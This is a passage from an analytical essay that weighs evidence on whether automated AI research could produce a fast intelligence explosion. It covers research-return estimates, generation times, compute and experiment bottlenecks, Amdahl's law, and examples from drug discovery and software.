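| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none | 1 to 4 |

In this table, only the figures for language models have both a central estimate and an entire range above 1. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with anything from rapid fading to strong acceleration. The studies are also not independent. Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that both Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates.

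Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out some of the research that improved them. Including every vision paper would add a lot of irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

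They therefore tried a second method, based on what OpenAI put into its research between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times more efficient to train each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, because it takes up about that share of research budgets. Their figures imply

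$$r=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

which is just below the threshold. This method misses research done outside the company. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate.

The weight on computing power also matters because, in a self-sustaining acceleration, AI labour grows but the hardware for experiments does not. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour accounts for only a third of the research input, all their estimates should be divided by three. The figure for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of the others would stay above 1. Whether experiments limit research this much is disputed, but the adjustment is larger than most of the differences between the studies.

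GovAI gives another reason why past data may overstate software's contribution. Companies improved their software while rapidly adding hardware, and some of the software improvements work well only at large scale. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by retraining older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. Someone whose hardware never grew would have gained only the remaining factor of 2.6 over those 11 years.

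Other omissions could make the true $r$ higher. Most estimates cover only a model's initial training on large amounts of data, and leave out later training and better tools for using the finished model. They also count greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, although one outstanding researcher may find something that a thousand ordinary ones would miss.

### From the value of r to a speed-up

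GovAI used Ho and Whitfill's figures to work out how quickly fully automated research might speed up. Averaged over the three subfields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, efficiency must double

$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.39}\approx8.5\text{ times}$$

GovAI assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent progress in training efficiency. The total comes to about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that $r$ stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears.

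The result depends on more than $r$. An average $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that $\lambda$ cannot exceed 1. Since

$$\lambda-\beta=\lambda\left(1-\frac1r\right)$$

a smaller $\lambda$ gives a slower acceleration even if $r$ is unchanged. With $\lambda$ at 1, and the same $r$ of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, it takes about three years. All of these would be extraordinary by historical standards, but only the shorter ones come close to what most people mean by a fast takeoff.

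The results also depend on the starting point. Forethought's simulation assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software, and it models only the software. If computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast just to keep AI progressing at its recent pace. GovAI's calculation, on the other hand, starts from today's rate of software progress, so it leaves out the sudden growth in the workforce when AI takes over the research.

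That growth could be enormous. GovAI estimates that OpenAI's hardware can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models generated about $5\times10^5$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

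Such a large workforce could cause a burst of progress even if $r$ were below 1. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 1.2, so $r$ is 0.5, and that efficiency has been doubling once a year. If automation suddenly made the workforce a thousand times larger, progress would at first be $1000^{0.6}$, or about 63, times faster, and would then slow down with every doubling. Despite the slowdown, this would count as an intelligence explosion, because the first five doublings would take about three months instead of five years, and the next five would take about two more years.

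This example exaggerates in two ways. AI will probably take over research gradually, so companies will already have made some of these gains by the time the last tasks are automated. And as Ho and Whitfill stress, economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few per cent a year. They point out that it puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current state of the software limits how much extra labour can achieve at once, but researchers have less data for estimating it. Even so, the example shows that $r$ mainly determines whether acceleration can last, and is a much weaker guide to the size of the initial burst.

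### The time it takes to go round the loop

Someone has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help find the next one. The standard equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, so that a tiny gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. In his August 2026 paper, Ord calls the delay the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His examples range from seconds for an agent that redesigns the software around it, to months for a better way of training models, to decades for a new kind of chip-making machine. Improvements with the shortest generation times change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly.

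If every round takes the same time, efficiency remains finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. In the example in which $r$ is 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at 64 months. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only every three months, and that researchers work at a constant rate in between.

| Months from the start | Efficiency, continuous improvement | Efficiency, three-month rounds |
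|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 36 | 16 | 9.9 |
| 60 | 11,000 | 190 |
| 63 | 1.4 million | 330 |
| 66 | no finite value | 620 |

The two versions are close for the first year and then differ enormously. Progress in three-month rounds still accelerates. The first round improves efficiency by 16 per cent and the twenty-second by 89 per cent, so growth is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. Ord argues that we should expect this kind of growth whenever each round brings a larger proportional gain but the rounds cannot become arbitrarily short.

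The usual economic equation hides this possibility. Once AI does all the research, it makes the rate of improvement proportional to $A$ raised to the power $1+\lambda-\beta$. (Ord's paper uses the letter $r$ for this power.) If the power is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is even slightly greater, efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time. But other equations lie in between. For example, if

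$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A\ln A,\qquad\text{then}\qquad A(t)=A_0^{\,e^t}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting value, which must be greater than 1. This eventually outgrows any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks it could arise if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared their work.

For growth in rounds to reach infinity, Ord proves that two conditions must hold. The gains must add up without limit, and infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time. Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

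$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=4\text{ years}$$

For ability to reach infinity by some date, the rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If they took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total would grow without limit, and there would be no date by which infinitely many rounds had happened, however large the gain in each. But in Solomonoff's case, each round could add the same fixed amount of ability and ability would still reach infinity in four years.

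Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, since some experiments and training runs will always take time. He finds it plausible that progress will go through four stages. It is exponential while people set the pace, then faster than exponential as AI shortens each generation. Once generations are as short as they can be, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally it levels off as the software approaches some limit, which might be well short of the best possible intelligence.

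Under Ord's correction, progress no longer becomes infinite, but a takeoff can still be fast. He notes that if AI made research ten times faster and it then stayed at that speed, companies would still make a decade's worth of progress every year. Even with three-month rounds, the table shows a nearly twentyfold gain between the third and fifth years.

His analysis also implies a limit on what we can infer from measurements. Suppose that a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, ability would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every $t$, although someone who used the standard equation might conclude that it would reach infinity in a finite time. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on everything that happens later, so no finite set of measurements can settle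 it. An estimate of $r$ above 1 is evidence that progress would accelerate under similar conditions, but the evidence weakens as conditions change. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would show how much more the loop could speed up.

### More researchers or better ones?

Ord acknowledges that an equation in which $L$ grows with efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli notes that, under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

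Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Research needs all the tasks, so doing more of one makes up only partly for doing less of another. Let $\alpha$ be the share that AI can do, $L$ the number of human researchers, and $X$ the size of the AI workforce in human equivalents. If people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, total research capacity is

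$$R=\left[\alpha^{\frac1\sigma}X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\alpha)^{\frac1\sigma}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. (The formula applies while $\alpha$ is no greater than $X/(L+X)$. Beyond that point, people return to some of the automated tasks and capacity is simply $L+X$.)

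The next table applies the formula with $\sigma = 0.61$. It gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI workforce 10 times the human one | AI workforce 1,000 times the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 207 |

If an AI workforce ten times the size of the human one can do only half the tasks, making it a hundred times larger raises capacity from 4.3 to 5.8, because the work still has to wait for people to finish the other half. If the AI workforce instead stays the same size but the share of automated tasks rises from half to 90 per cent, capacity rises from 4.3 to 11. Automating the remaining tenth would then add nothing, because the same AI workers would be spread over more tasks. Large gains require both a larger AI workforce and a larger share of automated tasks.

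A self-sustaining acceleration therefore has to meet two conditions, each with its own version of $r$:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R}>1\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C=\frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}>1$$

In these formulas, $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_\alpha$ is the rate at which the share of tasks only people can do shrinks, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Research can keep accelerating without ever being fully automated, provided the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. This is an advantage over the standard model, which starts from full automation, something nobody has yet observed.

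Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. The continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so $r_E$ is about 1.07.

Tadepalli's capability estimate starts from METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software and the rest to additional computing power. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Software progress alone would then shrink the human share of the work by about 69 per cent a year, and his estimate of $r_C$ is 3.45.

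These values meet both conditions, but efficiency barely does. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from ranges that cover the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and in another 37 per cent only efficiency was too slow. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on data about past development. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations.

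Better data on efficiency would also reduce the uncertainty most. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's preferred source tracks the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it suggests that models become 3.2 times more efficient to run each year, with a 90 per cent range of 1.5 to 6.8. At the bottom of that range, efficiency would improve much more slowly than the number of research staff has been growing, and $r_E$ would be about 0.5.

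Even if $r_E$ is exactly 1.07, the acceleration would be slow. With $\lambda$ at 1 and GovAI's figure of 4.5 months for the first doubling, progress would take nearly eight years to become ten times faster. Efficiency would have to double about 51 times, a two-quadrillion-fold improvement, and software might well reach its limits long before then. So acceleration could sustain itself and still fall far short of a fast takeoff. For a tenfold speed-up within a year or two, either $r$ has to be well above 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, or a large automated workforce has to arrive quickly enough to cause a burst.

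The capability estimate looks more secure, but it rests on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Claude Opus 4.8's very different results in the two studies of whole research projects suggest that feedback matters at least as much as length. METR's tasks lean towards software, where feedback is usually good, so a trend based on them may overstate how quickly AI is taking over open-ended research.

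Tadepalli's model may also understate the effect of very capable AI. If an AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, all the other work might become more productive too, but the model would include only the greater efficiency on that one task.

The model also assumes that all the computing power runs AI researchers and none is used to test their ideas. While it can show how quickly the automated workforce might grow, it doesn't show how long those researchers would wait for experimental results.

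## What besides intelligence limits the pace of invention?

Kelly's 2017 essay ends with an objection that would apply even to machines far more intelligent than people. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers would need many more experiments, some of which would give contradictory results and require further experiments, and nobody can hurry a living cell's metabolism. He adds that even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

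Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but Kelly points out that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves things out. Finding out whether the omissions matter requires comparing the simulation with the real process, which can't be sped up. This limit is often less serious than he implies. Weather forecasters leave out almost every detail of the atmosphere and still predict tomorrow's weather within hours, and they can use a model thousands of times once they have tested it.

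Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery considerably. He rejects only the idea that a superhuman machine would bring instant progress, but a fast takeoff could take months, so it doesn't require instant progress. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of invention is thinking, and how much faster the rest can go.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 90 of them thinking and writing code, and 10 waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days. The experiment still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster.

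In general, if a share $u$ of the original time stays as it was and the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{u+\dfrac{1-u}{s}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of time that stays as it was | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest a million times faster |
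|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5 per cent | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, reducing the share of work it doesn't speed up matters much more than making it faster still. If that share is a tenth, going from 100 times faster to a million times faster on the rest raises the overall speedup only from 9.2 times to 10. Automating half of that tenth, with AI still 100 times faster, raises it from 9.2 to 17.

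The formula also implies that the largest gains come when most of the work is already automated. If AI works 100 times faster than people, automating 15 per cent of the work instead of 10 per cent makes the project about 6 per cent faster, while automating 95 per cent instead of 90 makes it 83 per cent faster. Small gains today could therefore be followed by large ones later, provided the share of work that isn't automated keeps shrinking.

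People can also redesign the project to shorten the wait. Few researchers would have tried hard to do this before AI, when waiting took a tenth of the time, but afterwards it takes 92 per cent, so they have a strong reason to find a shorter experiment. If they halve the wait to five days, the project runs 17 times as fast as it did originally.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many projects finish each year. A laboratory with ten times the equipment could run ten times as many projects at once, though each would take as long as before. This would be very useful in medicine, where developing one drug rarely depends on finishing another. Running projects in parallel helps less with recursive self-improvement, because each round builds on the results of the last.

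### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the GovAI paper that calculated a tenfold speed-up within 17 months, assumed there would be no bottlenecks. Besides diminishing returns, it names several possible ones: computing power, data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

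AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, much as particle physicists need a collider. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90 per cent went on experiments, meaning all training that did not directly shape a released model. Automated researchers would need the same chips, so if the stock of chips were fixed, a larger AI workforce would leave less hardware for testing its ideas. According to the paper, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

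Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They looked at how AI companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes that response. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing, and companies then use 2 per cent more computing per researcher, $\sigma$ is 2. Economists call the two inputs substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1, because plenty of one can then make up for a lack of the other, and complements when it is below 1.

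Whitfill and Wu combined computing power for research, $K$, and labour, $L$, into research effort with a formula of the same kind as Tadepalli's:

$$F=\left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. The next table shows what happens to research effort if labour increases while computing stays the same, starting from equal amounts and with $\gamma$ at one half.

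| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.583 | 330 times | no limit |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

One study used 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, and got two opposite results. When it counted computing power directly, $\sigma$ was 2.58. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. On this estimate, a large automated workforce could make enormous progress on existing chips.

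However, researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Computing became cheaper, but the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure, their estimate of $\sigma$ was −0.10. $\sigma$ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

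The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, which put research at a third of the amount for training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio also looks very different from the 90 per cent figure for experiments, partly because that figure counts training runs for models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

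A different way of calculating the price of computing lowered the high estimate of $\sigma$ from 2.58 to 0.89. At that value, labour and computing are technically complements rather than substitutes, which rules out unlimited acceleration unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Even so, the table shows that a thousandfold increase in labour would produce 16 times the research effort. Whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1 determines whether effort can grow without limit, but a fast takeoff depends much more on whether $\sigma$ is close to 0.

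### Can researchers get more from each experiment?

If small experiments reliably predicted what works in large models, companies could run thousands of them for the price of one near-frontier test. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed ability to extrapolate wouldn't remove the bottleneck, because companies already rely on it. To remove it, AI would have to get better at extrapolating as it improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites practitioners who say many ideas do well in small experiments but work poorly at scale.

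Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, offer evidence that some of these failures are avoidable. They studied scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. A common version is

$$\text{error}(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $p$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and $d$ is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other five values to the results of small training runs and use them to predict larger ones. Many have found that runs with fewer than 100 million adjustable numbers give unreliable predictions.

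Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning. Before training a model, a developer chooses settings such as how strongly each example changes it. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best result in a model with 4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 28.1 per cent in one with 134 million. The smallest models take less than an hour to train on a single chip, so an exhaustive search is practical, and AI agents could presumably run it.

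This is encouraging, but the largest model Lourie and colleagues tested had 268 million adjustable numbers, and Google's PaLM, released in 2022, was about 2,000 times larger. They caution that small errors accumulate in long extrapolations. Their method covers changes to a model's design, not to its training data, and a lower prediction error doesn't always bring the abilities people want. In earlier work they cite, as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved predictably with scale.

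Researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments. TasteVal's compute multiplier, which averaged 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, measures this saving. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If this trend held in real AI research, better choices could soon matter more than any likely purchase of chips.

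There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The models' final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models now reach the experts' level with much less computing, but they are not pulling ahead of it any faster. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback. They stress that doing the same work in half the time is different from having twice as many chips. A larger cluster lets a researcher run more experiments at once, but each round of results takes just as long to arrive.

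Computing power may not yet be the main limit on weaker agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's Codex agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips. Its work did not improve, with the average score from an automated reviewer going from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to the way the agent designed its experiments. Computing power could become the main limit once agents design experiments well.

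Companies can also buy more chips, and better AI brings in money to pay for them. Adding chips depends on factories and power stations, so it is slower than improving software.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is more capable than they are.

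In mathematics and programming, developers have largely avoided this problem by having a model attempt a problem many times and training it on the attempts that a computer can verify. This method suits the parts of AI research that a computer can score quickly, but a biology experiment may take weeks and give a noisy result. Better algorithms could also get more out of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most past algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data, in which case data may never become a bottleneck. People learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text used to train a frontier model, so learning can evidently be much more efficient.

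Tasks that resist automation could slow down everything else. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which automation can overcome such tasks if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Under Amdahl's law, if half of the work is not automated, the whole can speed up by at most a factor of 2. If that half then shrinks by half every six months, the maximum rises to 32 within two years. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will remain difficult to automate or how quickly their share is falling.

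AI may also speed up one part of a system and leave another part behind. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, so that overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac1A=\frac1{A_1}+\frac1{A_2}$$

Suppose the two processes cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The whole system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. A further tenfold improvement to the same process raises the total only to about 2. This pattern is called a growth spurt, because progress is fast at first and then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process too.

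Rapid progress can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect version can be at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. Rapid gains in easily checked work are therefore weak evidence that AI will soon invent a better kind of model.

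A frontier training run can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needed a new run of that length, there could be at most about four generations a year, however quickly automated researchers worked. A company could overlap its runs, but it would then have to start the later ones before it had learned from the earlier ones.

Developers don't always need a new training run, though. They can train an existing model further, give it better tools or let it reason for longer. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues surveyed such improvements and found that most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run.

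More efficient training would also help. If efficiency improved tenfold, a company could train an equally good model on the same chips in nine days instead of 90. So far, companies have mostly used such gains to train better models in the same amount of time, but they might choose shorter runs if they were racing to produce new generations quickly. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

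### From a molecule to a medicine

Outside computing, the part of invention that AI cannot speed up is often much larger. One example is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme involved in scarring called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. The company says it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for the formal safety tests that precede human trials.

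In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published results from 71 patients in China who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the result is promising but far from conclusive, and the drug still needed larger and longer trials. The project was then about six years old, and testing had already taken roughly three times as long as design.

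A 2010 study by Steven Paul and colleagues gives typical durations for the drug industry. Getting from a chosen target to a candidate molecule took about 4.5 years. Laboratory safety tests, three phases of human trials and regulatory approval took another nine. If AI reduced the 4.5 years to 18 months, the total would fall from 13.5 years to 10.5, making the process 1.3 times as fast. If AI designed a perfect candidate instantly, the total would still be nine years, or 1.5 times as fast.

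Those nine years can be shortened, however. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it that December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, as Kelly would expect, but the whole process took 11 months instead of nine years. Companies overlapped steps that they normally do in sequence, governments paid for factories in advance, and infections were so common that the trials quickly showed that the vaccine worked. A trial for a disease that worsens over years can't produce a result so soon, even with more money and intelligence.

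AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI doubled the success rate, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. Early evidence is mixed. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. In the harder second phase, which tests whether a drug works, only about 40 per cent had succeeded. That is close to the industry's usual rate, although few molecules had reached that phase.

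### More code, fewer extra programs

Even purely digital work has slow steps. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Before a program is ready for release, somebody has to decide what it should do, review the code and test it. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else stayed the same, a 30 per cent rise in releases would imply that coding had been only about 36 per cent of the work. This estimate is rough because 180 per cent was the largest effect found, and more code isn't the same as faster coding. The figure for downloads suggests another limit, since users have only so much time to try new programs and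 some of the additional ones may not be worth having.

An AI company doing research on its own models avoids part of this problem because it doesn't need the public to download each improvement. But it still has to review and test code before using it in an expensive training run.

### A century in a decade, or a normal technology?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, she asks, how many years of progress at the old human pace would the fields make in each calendar year? Some people expect centuries' worth within months. Others think AI must first automate the physical work of making chips and robots, but that the world would still become unrecognisable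 within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly, or only to keep it from slowing down.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limit. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and their ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

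One argument against a fast takeoff is that much useful knowledge comes only from experience. Developers of driverless cars had to put vehicles on real roads, learn from what went wrong and expand gradually, since a mistake could kill someone. More intelligence might have let them run fewer trials, but nobody could have known in advance which rare situations would cause trouble.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, argues that a century of technological progress would more likely than not fit into less than a decade. By its estimate, human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year. After allowing for diminishing returns, it estimates that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In its conservative scenario, effort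 grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

The paper concedes that experiments, equipment and physical labour would slow invention, but gives three reasons why they wouldn't prevent it from accelerating. First, average progress can be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stand still. Second, researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Third, AI systems could study a subject for longer than any human lifetime and combine expertise from many fields.

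To allow for physical bottlenecks, Forethought raises the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, and its conservative scenario still supplies a thousand times more than that. This is the weakest step, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu's opposite estimates show how much depends on that assumption, even in AI research. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, a thousandfold surplus of thinking adds almost nothing.

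Amdahl's law gives a rough test. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so if every technology needed the same mixture of thinking and physical work, the part that AI couldn't speed up would have to be less than a tenth of the work. For drugs, it is about two-thirds. Forethought's reply about averages avoids this problem by allowing some fields to advance much faster than others. If half of all technology continued at its old pace, the other half would need to advance at 19 times its old pace for the average speed-up to be tenfold. But fields depend on one another. A better theory of batteries has to wait for someone to make the material, and a new chip design has to wait for a factory.

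The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Forethought's century of progress mainly covers what researchers discover and develop, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how long people take to use it. Laboratories could produce many inventions while hospitals and factories changed slowly. The two sides do disagree about whether large amounts of thinking can replace experience of the world. Judging by the drug and software figures, it has so far replaced only part of that experience.

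### Which fields should move first?

Progress should come soonest where trials are cheap, quick and easy to judge. Mathematics is the least limited field on all three counts. A mathematician needs no samples, patients or permission, and a computer can check a formal proof mechanically. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann Hypothesis covers less than six weeks, and volunteers certified the proof the day after he released it. People take longer to understand a proof, but a machine can use the verified theorem in its next proof before they do.

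Software comes next, especially where a program can be scored automatically, as in AlphaEvolve's search for faster algorithms. AI research only partly belongs in this group, because new training methods are slow and expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could speed up in work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms and much of mathematics and coding, without speeding up similarly in the wider economy. They also say these gains might eventually carry over to tasks that are harder to check.

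Materials science and parts of biology should benefit wherever simulations are accurate, but only up to the point where someone has to make the material or molecule. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GNoME predicted about 380,000 stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them, or about one in 500. Automated laboratories could narrow that gap, and better predictions would help chemists decide which crystals to make, but each sample still has to be mixed, heated and measured.

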